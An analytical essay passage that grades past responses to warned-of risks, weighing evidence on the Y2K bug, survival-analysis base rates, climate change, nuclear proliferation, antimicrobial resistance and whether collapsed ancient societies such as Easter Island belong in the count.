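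But Italy did make repairs. By one estimate, its government and businesses spent $2.5 billion, or about $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States and $38 in Venezuela. Telephone lines are a crude substitute for the number of computer systems, which nobody had counted. The figures also appear to cover only 1999, and American organisations had been working on the bug for years by then. The research firm that compiled them put total American spending at $134 billion, or about $780 per line. If Italy spent little before 1999, the United States spent about eight times as much per line as Italy did.

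Koskinen attributed the good results in poorer countries to their low dependence on digital technology. Many of their power stations and telephone exchanges used analogue controls that did not process dates. This explanation is plausible for India, which had 19 telephones per 1,000 people when Sweden had 679. It is much less plausible for Italy, which had about 450, not far below the United States at about 640. Quiggin is right to reject it for rich countries. He adds that the least advanced users of computers should have suffered most, since they relied on the oldest programs.

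Another explanation is that countries that started late benefited from repairs made elsewhere. Multinational companies fixed their foreign sites, and suppliers corrected products that they sold everywhere. Repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, but better tools later cut this to a few cents, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations had set up to help governments share information. Late starters could also skip work that others had shown to be unnecessary. For example, engineers concluded after about a year of testing that lifts were safe.

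Italy is therefore a poor example of an untreated country. If shared repairs raised an unprepared country's chance of a quiet day from 10% to 50%, a quiet day would lower the probability of a serious danger to 33%, not 9%. Quiggin replies that if countries could rely on other people's work, Australia should have done so too. That is a good argument against Australia's spending, but not evidence that every country could have waited, because somebody had to do the work first.

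A fairer comparison would use the same system in two places, one with a warning and one without. Martyn Thomas quotes a report of such a case from 31 December 1996. A program at an aluminium plant subtracted the number of days elapsed from 366, got zero on the last day of the leap year, and shut the plant down, which damaged equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard about the failure in time and switched to manual control. The case also weakens Quiggin's argument that earlier leap years had caused no trouble worth reporting.

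### What testers found

Engineers could test for the bug before 2000 by setting a computer's clock forward, so the results don't depend on how New Year's Day went. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. A Swedish utility tried it on a nuclear plant's computers in 1998, and they shut down the reactor. Koskinen said Los Angeles County estimated that about 60% of its systems would have stopped without repairs.

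Testers also found that some fears were greatly exaggerated. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates and about three of those (4%) had faults. Forecasters in late 1998 and early 1999 had expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery, to fail. After tests in late 1999, the estimate fell to 0.001%. When equipment did fail a test, the result was often only a wrong date in a report.

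In a 2005 blog post, *Mini Y2K on the way*, Quiggin dismissed the test results as anecdotes because countries that had done almost nothing were unaffected. Most of the accounts do come from people who ran or advised the repair programmes and had reason to stress what they found. But many independent organisations reported faults, and the fault in two-digit years is easy to demonstrate on paper. The tests support the claim that payrolls, banking and public records were in real danger, but give little support to the fear that chips would shut down power grids and factories all over the world.

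### Small failures where large ones were predicted

If a danger was real and repairs were thorough but imperfect, some failures of the predicted kind should remain. Let *r* be the share of faults that people repaired and *F* the number of failures that still happened. Without repairs, the number would have been about:

failures without repairs = *F* / (1 − *r*)

If 500 failures occurred after people had repaired 95% of the faults, there would have been 10,000 failures without the repairs. If people had repaired only half the faults, the same 500 failures would imply a total of 1,000 without repairs. The remaining failures therefore show that the fault was real, but nobody can estimate how much harm the repairs prevented without knowing *r*. The formula also treats all faults as equally harmful. Most organisations repaired their most important systems first, so the failures they prevented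 were probably worse than the ones that happened.

The kinds of failure are more informative than the number. Billing systems, cash registers and court records went wrong in many countries, as programmers had warned. In Italy, a court system in Bari erased its 1999 data, and about 20 small town governments reported problems. Few electricity or telephone networks failed, even in countries that had started preparing late. This fits the test results, which showed that the software danger was real and the danger from chips was mostly a false alarm.

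### Forecasts made beforehand

Forecasts are better evidence about the Year 2000 bug than explanations offered after the date passed quietly, because a forecast could have turned out wrong. According to Internet Scout's summary, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, the Senate committee expected in early 1999 only "a bump in the road" in the United States but more serious trouble abroad, and was particularly worried about Russian nuclear power and missile systems. The forecast for the United States was right, but the forecast for other countries was wrong, and the committee later admitted to being somewhat surprised. The forecast for other countries matters more, because people who thought the bug was dangerous expected trouble mainly where repairs were behind schedule.

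The Cooperation Center's forecast was more accurate. E-Commerce Times reported before the date that the Center expected many errors with a "moderate" combined effect, partly because most infrastructure made limited use of digital controls. The low-dependence explanation was therefore already in use before the outcome was known, though it still doesn't explain Italy. Quiggin also predicted a mild outcome, in a September 1999 article headed "Y2K bug may never bite". He and the Center gave different reasons, so their success doesn't show which explanation was right. The people who had predicted the collapse of society were clearly wrong.

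### The preparedness paradox

When prevention works, the danger can look as if it had never been real, and people may conclude that the precautions were pointless. This is called the preparedness paradox. Martyn Thomas complains that people now use the Year 2000 bug as a reason to ignore expert warnings about climate change. Quiggin, who agrees with him about little else concerning the bug, noticed the same habit. He wrote in *An echo of Y2K* (2009) that most self-described global warming sceptics had gone along with the crowd before 2000, then regularly cited the bug in their arguments once the date had passed.

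The paradox also makes useless precautions look successful when the feared disaster would not have happened anyway. Quiggin pointed out that supporters of the repair programme ran little risk of being proved wrong, since they could credit any quiet outcome to the repairs. A list of past successes can therefore leave out real successes that now look like panics and include useless precautions whose effect nobody tested.

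Voters tend to undervalue prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra used American county election results and federal spending on natural disasters to show that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Politicians who want votes therefore have a reason to favor relief over preparedness.

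The finding is about natural disasters in one country. Governments and companies spent heavily in advance on the Year 2000 bug, which seems to contradict it, but the bug had a fixed deadline, and anyone who ignored it would have been easy to blame. By 1997 most audit firms had told their clients that they might not approve the accounts of companies without working systems. American managers also feared lawsuits, and Quiggin thinks this led them to make excessive repairs. Most dangers have no such deadline, so governments are more likely to prepare too little for them than too much.

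### The grade

The Year 2000 bug counts as "danger disputed". Koskinen's side has good evidence that unrepaired software would have disrupted payments, payrolls and public records, and "prevented" would be a fair grade for that part of the problem. Quiggin's side has good evidence that the fears about chips were wrong and that many organisations could have spent much less. The two sides dispute whether the remaining danger, which might have caused a few weeks of confusion or a financial crisis, was large enough to count as a hard technological risk at all.

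Better studies could have narrowed that range, but Quiggin notes in *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the event, that there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on how bad the problem was or whether a cheaper response would have worked. The official reviews came mostly from the people who had run the programmes, and neither side has changed its mind much since.

A related fault may provide another test in 2038, when the time format used by some Unix computers will run out, although the Senate committee expected no widespread problems. If organisations record beforehand which systems they have repaired and which they have not, researchers will be able to compare the two groups, which nobody planned to do for 2000.

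## Grading risks that are not over

By the first week of January 2000, people could see that the Year 2000 bug had done little damage, though they still disagree about why. Climate change, nuclear proliferation and antimicrobial resistance are unfinished cases. Nobody yet knows how they will end, so anyone calculating a base rate has to decide whether and how to count them.

### Why unfinished cases stay in the count

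Leaving out unfinished cases biases the success rate, in a direction that depends on the kind of danger. A sudden danger such as nuclear war stays unfinished until the disaster happens or people remove the danger for good, which they rarely manage, so most finished cases of this kind will be disasters. With slow harms the bias runs the other way. Leaded petrol for cars is finished because governments ended its use, and asbestos is unfinished because many governments have not done the same, so a list of finished slow harms would consist mostly of successes.

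Counting unfinished cases as successes is misleading. A bridge that has stood for two years has passed a much easier test than one that has stood for fifty, so counting both as equal successes overstates how reliably bridges last.

Medical researchers face this problem whenever a drug trial ends while many of the patients are still alive. They use survival analysis, which includes data on each patient for as long as that patient was observed. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard method in 1958. It divides time into periods, calculates what share of the patients who started each period survived it, and multiplies the shares to get the chance of surviving all the periods.

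The same method works for risks. In an imaginary set of ten, a risk counts as contained if its disaster has not happened. Four ended in disaster, two in the first decade after the warning, one in the second and one in the third. People permanently removed a fifth risk, whose warning came thirty years ago. The other five could still end in disaster. Three of their warnings came ten years ago and two came twenty years ago.

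| Decade after the warning | Risks contained at the start and observed for the whole decade, or until disaster | Disasters | Share that came through | Share still contained since the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 2 | 80% | 80% |
| Second | 5 | 1 | 80% | 64% |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 50% | 32% |

Only five risks appear in the second decade because two had already ended in disaster and three are too recent to have reached it. Those three still count in the first decade because they stayed contained throughout it. The estimated chance that a risk stays contained for thirty years is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 32%. Dropping the five risks that are not over would give one success in five, or 20%, while counting them all as successes would give six in ten, or 60%.

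The 32% is a rough figure because the last step is based on two risks. The method also assumes that recent dangers will fare as older ones did from the same age onward, which is wrong if newer technologies are harder to control.

It also needs an event that clearly counts as failure, such as a nuclear attack. Climate change and antimicrobial resistance cause harm gradually, so someone must first decide how much harm counts as failure.

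### Two yardsticks

The response to a risk can be graded against what people feared would happen if nobody acted, or against what governments promised. The response to ozone depletion does well by both standards, which is partly why people cite it so often. Unfinished cases tend to do much better against the fears than against the promises.

Both yardsticks can mislead. Measuring against fears rewards exaggeration, because people get more credit when a more alarming forecast fails to come true. Measuring against promises penalises ambition, since a government can easily keep its promises if it made almost none.

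### Climate change

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to keep global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. That year, Climate Action Tracker, a project that assesses governments' climate policies, estimated that existing policies would lead to about 3.6°C of warming by 2100. In *Little change in warming outlook for four years* (2025), the project estimated about 2.6°C and credited the agreement with national reforms that would probably not have happened otherwise. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) raised the estimate to 2.7°C, mostly because of updated data, not new policies.

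Projected warming fell by 0.9°C in eleven years, which is a large improvement, but nearly all of the fall came before about 2020. The latest projection ranges from 2.2°C to 3.4°C, so the world could still become almost as hot as people expected in 2015. Some of the fall might have happened without climate policy because solar panels became cheaper, although subsidies helped lower their price.

The UN Environment Programme's annual emissions gap report compares projected emissions with the levels the Paris Agreement requires. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), the 2026 edition projects 2.8°C of warming under current policies and 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges. Also meeting their net-zero targets, by removing as much greenhouse gas as they emit, would lower this to about 2.1°C. Five years earlier, the equivalent projection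 with net-zero pledges was 2.2°C, according to The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026).

Changes in UNEP's warming projections from one edition to the next are a poor measure of progress. The projection for current policies fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, but the *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributed 0.1°C of the improvement to changes in method. The projection for pledges then rose from 2.3–2.5°C to 2.6°C in 2026. Anne Olhoff, one of the researchers, said in Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* that the outlook was worse because the United States had formally left the Paris Agreement and researchers had revised past emissions upwards.

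The record is bad when measured against the promise. UNEP now considers it impossible to limit warming to 1.6°C. On the best path it found, warming peaks at 1.7°C to 1.8°C around mid-century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That return would require removing some 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and nobody knows whether that is feasible. Emissions would also have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but the pledges, if countries keep them, would cut emissions by 11% to 15%.

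The latest UN climate conference, COP31 in Antalya, Türkiye, did little to close that gap. It ended two days late, on 22 November 2026, without its main political statement. Governments had agreed at COP28 in Dubai to move away from fossil fuels, but the final draft in Antalya did not mention them. The European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that objected, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

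Accounts differ on who was to blame for this. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for threatening to walk out, but they write for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of poorer countries. Sources in the Turkish presidency told Hürriyet Daily News, for *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels and that the EU had then objected to provisions on trade. The presidency counted 36 agenda items on which countries agreed, including rules for carbon markets and an extended programme to help workers through the transition, but these did not include the programme on cutting emissions.

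Emissions are better evidence than the outcome of a conference, because they can improve even when a conference fails. They grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The total for 2025 was about the same as for 2024, within a wide margin of error. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions and 124 increased them, according to Down To Earth's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026). Scientists at the Global Carbon Budget estimate that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4% in 2026. LBC's *World faces ‘irrecoverable overshoot’ on warming without rapid action* attributes the fall to solar and wind power and to the war in Iran, and only the first is a climate success.

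Climate change fits the definition of "not controlled" better than that of "held so far", because the harm is already under way and efforts so far have not stopped it. An optimist can still grade it "held so far", since the hottest futures that people feared in 2015 now look less likely.

The grade also depends on the promise and starting year chosen. The improvement of 0.9°C covers 56% of the distance from 3.6°C to 2°C, but only 43% of the distance to 1.5°C. Measured from 2021, when Climate Action Tracker's projection was already 2.7°C, there has been no progress.

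A single year of falling emissions wouldn't be enough to decide the grade. Emissions fell sharply in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and rebounded the next year. The planet keeps warming for about as long as people add carbon dioxide to the air, so the optimist needs the world to reach net-zero carbon dioxide emissions before warming passes 2°C, in which case the grade would be "controlled late". If warming passes 2°C first, governments will have broken the main promise of the Paris Agreement, though an optimist could still say that 2.2°C is much better than 3.6°C.

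### Nuclear proliferation

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 unless efforts to stop the spread succeeded. In 1975 there were six or seven, depending on whether you count India, which had tested a single device the year before. There are now nine: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

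Compared with Kennedy's forecast, this is one of the best results among the twelve cases, but the forecast may have been too high. Kennedy was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests, so he had reason to stress the danger. Some countries that could have built a bomb, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection and might have held back without a treaty. Maas's count of 31 to 38 states that started or considered weapons programmes is better evidence that the danger was real, since many of them went beyond merely being able to build a bomb.

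The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, recognises five nuclear powers. They agreed to negotiate in good faith towards giving up their nuclear weapons, and the other members agreed not to acquire any. Israel probably had nuclear weapons by then, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired them since. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

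The promise to disarm has a mixed record. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and 12,241 in January 2025, a fall of more than 80%. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) gives the 2025 figure and reports that some countries are now enlarging their stockpiles. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

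NPT members normally meet every five years to review the treaty. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The last conference to agree on one was in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The main dispute was over Iran, which has enriched uranium nearly to weapons grade but says its programme is civilian. The United States and Israel had started bombing Iran in February, and President Trump said the war was meant to stop it from getting a nuclear weapon. Iran has not let inspectors into the sites that American aircraft bombed in June 2025, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026).

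Delegates failed to agree even on a weak text. By the last day the draft no longer called on Washington and Moscow to negotiate a replacement for New START, and it did not mention North Korea's weapons.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also broke down over a single regional issue, which suggests that the failures reflect regional conflicts more than weak support for the treaty. But the disagreements extend beyond Iran. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, found that members were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The treaty stays in force whether or not a conference reaches agreement.

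An optimist can grade nuclear proliferation "prevented" because there are nine nuclear states, fewer than the 15 or 20 Kennedy warned of. A pessimist can grade it "not controlled" because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes only five, and no treaty now limits the two largest arsenals. "Held so far" is the most defensible grade, because the spread has been slow but another country could still build a bomb.

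No new country has acquired nuclear weapons since North Korea's first test, in 2006, but this is only weak evidence that the danger has fallen. Four countries, counting South Africa, have acquired them in the 56 years since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, or about one every 14 years. If that rate had never changed, the chance of a twenty-year gap would be about one in four (*e*^(−20 × 4/56)).

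If Iran tested a weapon and two or three neighbours then built their own, the pessimist would be right. One new nuclear state might not be enough, since North Korea's test did not lead Japan or South Korea to follow. An event that would prove the optimist right is much harder to name. Unless countries abolish nuclear weapons, they can succeed only by continuing not to build them, so this case may stay unresolved for as long as people know how to make a bomb.

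### Antimicrobial resistance

Antimicrobial resistance means that microbes survive the drugs meant to kill them. The best-known warning came in 2014, when a review for the British government led by the economist Jim O'Neill said resistance could kill 10 million people a year by 2050. The figure came from scenarios in which resistance rose steeply, and it covered HIV and malaria as well as bacterial infections. In 2016 Marlieke de Kraker and two colleagues argued in *PLOS Medicine* that the data were too poor to support such estimates.

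Two large studies in *The Lancet* have since given better figures for bacteria. In both, a death is *attributable* to resistance if the patient would have lived had the same infection responded to drugs. It is *associated* with resistance if a resistant infection played a part, even if a treatable infection might also have killed the patient. Christopher Murray and colleagues estimated in 2022 that 1.27 million deaths in 2019 were attributable to resistance and 4.95 million were associated with it. In 2024 Mohsen Naghavi and colleagues estimated 1.14 million and 4.71 million for 2021, and projected 1.91 million and 8.22 million for 2050 if present trends continue.

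The projection of 1.91 million deaths is less than a fifth of O'Neill's 10 million, but most of the gap probably comes from different methods, different diseases and a less extreme scenario, so it would be wrong to credit people with saving the other 8 million. Climate projections have the same problem to a lesser degree, since UNEP can say how much of a change came from its methods. Nobody has worked that out for O'Neill's figure.

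The history since 1990 is a better basis for optimism. Naghavi and colleagues found that deaths from antimicrobial resistance among children under five more than halved between 1990 and 2021, while vaccination and clean water became more common. Among people aged 70 and over, deaths rose by more than 80%. Total deaths from resistance rose by less than 10% while the world's population grew by almost half, so the average person's risk of dying from it fell.

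In September 2024, governments at the UN General Assembly promised to cut deaths associated with bacterial resistance to about 4.5 million a year by 2030, 10% below the 2019 figure. The Lancet figure for 2021 was already 5% below the 2019 one, but it predates the target, and precautions against COVID-19 had reduced other infections that year. If deaths rose in a straight line from the 2021 estimate to the 2050 projection, there would be about 5.8 million in 2030, 30% above the target.

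Governments also promised that by 2030 at least 60% of countries would have a funded national plan against resistance. At the time, only about one country in nine had budgeted for its plan. In October 2025 WHO reported that one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 was resistant to the usual antibiotics, and that resistance had risen since 2018 in more than 40% of the combinations of microbe and drug that it monitors. Hospitals in poorer countries often test only their sickest patients, which probably makes the one-in-six figure too high but is less likely to explain the rise.

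The optimist grades antibiotic resistance "held so far", since most infections still respond to antibiotics and the collapse O'Neill described has not happened, while the pessimist grades it "not controlled". The definition again favours the pessimist, because resistance has killed more than a million people every year since 1990.

Unlike the other two cases, this one has a deadline. Governments will have kept their promise if estimates for 2030 show that associated deaths have fallen to 4.5 million, but the Lancet estimates for 2019 and 2021 each took about three years to appear, so the answer may not come until 2033. Even then the danger would remain, because bacteria will keep evolving. The pessimist's view would be confirmed if common infections that no available drug can treat spread widely. Naghavi and colleagues estimated that better care for infections and better access to antibiotics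 could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, so much of the remedy depends on hospitals and money rather than new drugs.

### How the yardstick changes the count

| Case | Compared with what people feared | Compared with what governments promised | Grade by the definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Held so far: 2.7°C, not 3.6°C | Not controlled: the 1.5°C limit is out of reach without overshoot | Not controlled |
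| Nuclear proliferation | Prevented: nine nuclear states, not 15 or 20 | Not controlled: nine nuclear states, not five, and no limits on the largest arsenals | Held so far |
| Antimicrobial resistance | Held so far: a projected 1.9 million deaths in 2050, not 10 million | Not controlled: deaths are projected to rise, not fall by 10% | Not controlled |

Optimists and pessimists mostly agree on the facts of these cases but disagree about what to compare them with. If "held so far" counts as success, all three cases are successes compared with what people feared, none are compared with what was promised, and one is by the definitions. In a class of twelve, the choice of standard alone can change the success rate by 25 percentage points, so an analyst should choose the standard before looking at the cases and apply it to all of them.

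## Whether collapsed societies belong in the class

All twelve cases come from the industrial age, and none involves the collapse of a whole society. Pessimists can object that this makes the class too favorable to optimism. They point to older societies that supposedly ruined themselves, such as the people of Easter Island, who lost their forest, and the Maya, who abandoned great cities in Central America.

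There is a good argument for including collapsed societies. Felling trees and irrigating fields are technologies, and people had strong reasons to continue using them because they needed the wood and grain. A list of modern successes leaves such failures out. Collapsed societies may also be the only total failures that anyone can study, because they avoid the problem of observer selection. When one island or kingdom fell, its neighbours were still there to notice.

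### Diamond, Tainter and Kemp

The geographer Jared Diamond made the best-known modern case in his book *Collapse* (2005). He defined collapse as a drastic fall in population, or in political, economic or social complexity, over a large area and for a long time. He looked for its causes in environmental damage, climate change, hostile neighbours, the loss of trading partners and, above all, the way people responded. He thought people often failed to respond because the damage came slowly. He suggested that nobody on Easter Island noticed the forest disappearing because each generation grew up with only slightly fewer trees than the one before.

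In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers and public works, and that each addition tends to bring less benefit than the last. Suppose a kingdom's first 100 tax collectors bring in enough grain to feed 1,000 people, the next 100 enough for 300, and the next 100 enough for only 80, which is less than they eat themselves. A kingdom in that position has little to spare when a drought or an invasion comes, and its people may prefer a simpler way of life. On Tainter's account, a collapse need not involve any particular danger that people should have controlled, so it is hard to fit into a class of risks.

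Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, blames inequality for societal collapse. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025) he argues that states arise where rulers can seize stored goods such as grain, control the best weapons and stop people from leaving. Competition for status and wealth then weakens the state until a rebellion or a natural disaster brings it down. According to *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of Kemp, he lists AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change among the threats to today's global society. Kemp also complains that earlier writers relied on a few "cherry-picked" cases, often islands or isolated communities.

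### Easter Island

Diamond's most famous example, Easter Island, is one of those islands. In his account, known as the ecocide theory, about 15,000 people lived there before they destroyed the forest, and famine and war followed in the 1600s. European visitors in the 1700s estimated the population at between 1,500 and 3,000, so 80% to 90% of the islanders would have died.

Nobody had counted the people of Rapa Nui before the first Europeans arrived in 1722, so the supposed peak population of 15,000 was a guess. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, looked for genetic evidence of the crash. They sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains a Paris museum had acquired in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. These people were born after the supposed crash but probably before the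 1860s, when slave raids and disease destroyed most of the population.

Their method uses the associations that chance creates, in a small population, between gene variants at different points on the genome. Reproduction breaks up associations between distant points within a few generations, but those between neighbouring points last much longer. By comparing the two, geneticists can estimate how large a population was at different times. The result is an effective population size, which roughly reflects how many people passed on their genes rather than how many were alive. For Easter Island, it was lowest about 800 years before the 15 people were born, which the team links to the small group that first settled there. It then rose steadily, with no sign of a crash in the 1600s.

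Because different histories can leave similar patterns, the team also simulated many of them, varying the date and depth of a second crash and the rate of growth before it. The simulations with no second crash matched the real genomes best, and those in which the population fell to half its size or less did not match. A smaller fall is harder to exclude, but the ecocide theory depends on a very large one. The team adds that steady growth from a small founding group could have produced the roughly 3,000 people Europeans found.

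The islanders did lose their forest, probably to felling and to rats that the settlers brought. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues say their genetic data cannot be used to judge this ecological damage. But the well-documented population crash came after European contact. In the 1860s slave raiders from Peru kidnapped a third of the islanders, and smallpox then reduced the population to about 110. Anyone who classed Easter Island as "not controlled" in 2005 would have counted a collapse before European contact that probably never happened.

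### Salt in Mesopotamia and the Maya cities

Mesopotamia, in what is now Iraq, is closer to a warning. Irrigation raises the water table, and when the water evaporates it leaves salt in the soil. In 1958 Thorkild Jacobsen and Robert Adams argued that this salt had ruined farming in the south. Farmers gave up wheat for barley, which tolerates salt better, and Jacobsen and Adams estimated that yields fell by about two-thirds between 2400 and 1700 BC. Temple surveyors had recorded salty patches in the fields, so some people knew about the problem.

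In 1985 Marvin Powell, who studied the ancient farming texts, replied that Jacobsen and Adams had misread the evidence on yields and that farmers knew how to wash salt out of the soil. Other researchers have defended the theory. Even if they are right about the yields, wars and shifting rivers are also possible explanations for the decline of the southern cities.

The Maya case has even more competing explanations. Many cities in the southern lowlands emptied during the eighth and ninth centuries. Diamond blamed population growth, deforestation, drought, war, and kings who cared more about their own status than about these problems. Organikos' *Resilience, or Failure?* (2011) notes that he acknowledged archaeologists "still disagree vigorously among themselves". Patricia McAnany and Tomás Gallareta Negrón, who study the Maya, compared his account to Mel Gibson's film *Apocalypto* because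 it blames warlike divine kings who ignored their people's distress. The anthropologist Deborah Nichols asked whether Maya kings were really that powerful. *A Critique*, a review of Diamond's argument, adds that political conditions varied by region and that Maya traditions continued after the cities fell. Millions of people still speak Mayan languages.

### Whether "collapse" is the right word

McAnany and Norman Yoffee, a historian and archaeologist of Mesopotamia, edited *Questioning Collapse*, a book of replies to Diamond. In its opening chapter, *Why We Question Collapse and Study Human Resilience, Ecological Vulnerability*, McAnany and Yoffee (2010) argue that a society and its people very rarely come to a complete end. Governments can fall quickly, but families and beliefs change slowly, and people usually adapt. They cite Tainter as reaching a similar conclusion. They also doubt that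 a ruler's selfish decisions must lead to disaster generations later.

McAnany and Yoffee also ask why popular writers call some ancient societies successes and others failures. Many of the supposed failures have living indigenous descendants, and colonial rule did much to impoverish them. If writers judge a society partly by how its descendants live now, they may blame it for harm that conquerors did much later.

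According to Savage Minds' *questioning collapse* (2010), Diamond's review of the book called its approach a "naively optimistic redefinition" and said that its contributors had no other explanation for what happened. He has a point, because the Maya cities did empty. A base rate should reflect whether people controlled a danger, and descendants can survive one that their ancestors handled very badly. Europeans survived the Black Death, for example, without having it under control.

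Kemp raises a different difficulty by arguing that the fall of a state was often good for ordinary people. He says that by the end of the Western Roman Empire people were about 8 cm shorter than earlier trends would have predicted, and that people around the Mediterranean began to grow taller again only after Rome declined. Height is a rough guide to diet and health, and many other things changed at the same time. But if he is right, the end of an empire could have helped its farmers even when it was disastrous for its rulers.

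The surviving record also favours the rulers' view. Stone palaces last while wooden tools rot, and most early writing served the powerful. The Egyptian text *Admonitions of Ipuwer* describes the fall of the Old Kingdom as a time of civil war and cannibalism, but Kemp says complaints about poor people getting richer take up much more of it. He accepts that 99.99% of the people of those millennia are missing from the historical record, according to Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026).

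### How long states last

Diamond also wrote about societies that succeeded. He described how the shoguns of Tokugawa Japan restricted felling and restored their forests, and how the people of Tikopia, a tiny Pacific island, limited their numbers and gave up keeping pigs. But he chose the successes, like the failures, because of how they had ended.

The nearest thing to a sampling list is a database of states. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, including Kemp, applied survival analysis to hundreds of premodern states, some of which lasted far longer than most. They used two data sets, one of 324 states from 2000 BC to AD 1800, which Kemp had compiled, and another of 291, according to the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). An earlier study of 42 empires had found that a state was as likely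 to end at 20 years old as at 200. Scheffer and colleagues found instead that the risk rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. The pattern remained when they excluded dynasties, which often end because of succession quarrels.

The data have serious limits as a record of failure. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, explains that an end date may mark the breakdown of a whole society, a coup, or a change of government such as Rome's shift from republic to empire. Some dates are also debatable. Historians could date the end of the Byzantine Empire to the Ottoman capture of Constantinople in 1453, the crusaders' sack of the city in 1204, or the empire's loss of much of its territory in the seventh century. The team therefore used both early and late estimates.

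Many states ended because a neighbour conquered them. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates Old World history, and in its simulation only 30% of states broke down from within, while growing rivals annexed the rest. That figure doesn't come from historical records, but it shows why a state's end date isn't evidence that the state destroyed itself.

Kemp also excluded 30 societies from his data set, including the Maya, Easter Island and the Indus Valley civilisation, because he could not tell whether they were states or because experts disagreed about their dates. The largest list available therefore omits some of the most famous collapsed societies, and the same uncertainties make them doubtful cases in an argument about AI.

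### What a fair sample would need

Even a list of end dates can correct a common mistake, which is to assume that if a society fell soon after damaging its environment, the damage must have been the cause. Kirkus Reviews' *Goliath's Curse* quotes Kemp's figures for how long states lasted on average, 326 years for all states and 155 for the largest. If a state has the same chance of ending in every year and lasts *L* years on average, then:

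chance of ending within a century of any given event = 1 − *e*^(−100/*L*)

If states last 326 years on average, 26% of them would end within a century of clearing their forests even if the clearing did no harm, and the share rises to 48% if they last 155 years on average. These figures are rough because a state's real risk of ending changes with its age, but a writer with hundreds of states to choose from could easily find a dozen apparent cases of ecological suicide.

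A fair test would look for the same danger in every state on the list, whether or not it fell. Researchers can reconstruct forest loss from pollen in lake mud, for example. Suppose they did this for 200 states and found that 50 had lost most of their trees. If 20 of those 50 fell within a century, and so did 60 of the other 150, the share would be 40% in both groups, and losing the forest would have made no difference. If only 30 of the other 150 fell, or 20%, forest loss would have been associated with twice the risk. The 20 deforested states that fell would be the same in both examples, so researchers could distinguish the two only by also studying the other states, which nobody writes books about.

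Researchers would also need evidence that people had recognised the danger, since the class includes only risks that somebody warned about. Few ancient societies could meet that condition. Islanders could see that trees were disappearing, but they had no science to predict what would follow. Kemp hopes to add causes and consequences to his data set, which would let researchers partly test whether a society meets the condition.

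### Where to put them

The weakest objection to including collapsed societies is that the harm was local. Laboratory escapes are often local too, and a society that lost everything would have failed more completely than any in the twelve cases. Local collapses, unlike global ones, leave outsiders who can take in refugees, but that is a reason to apply the result carefully, not to ignore it. The lack of a warning and the uncertainty about causes are much more serious objections, because they prevent an analyst from saying what danger people faced or whether they could have controlled it.

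Collapsed societies should be left out of the main rate and counted separately. The separate count should include only those with good evidence that people caused the danger, knew about it and suffered great harm from it. Easter Island does not qualify because its population crash probably never happened, and the Maya do not because the cause of their collapse is too uncertain. Salt build-up in Mesopotamian farmland comes closest, but scholars disagree about the crop yields, so for now it would have to be listed as "danger disputed".

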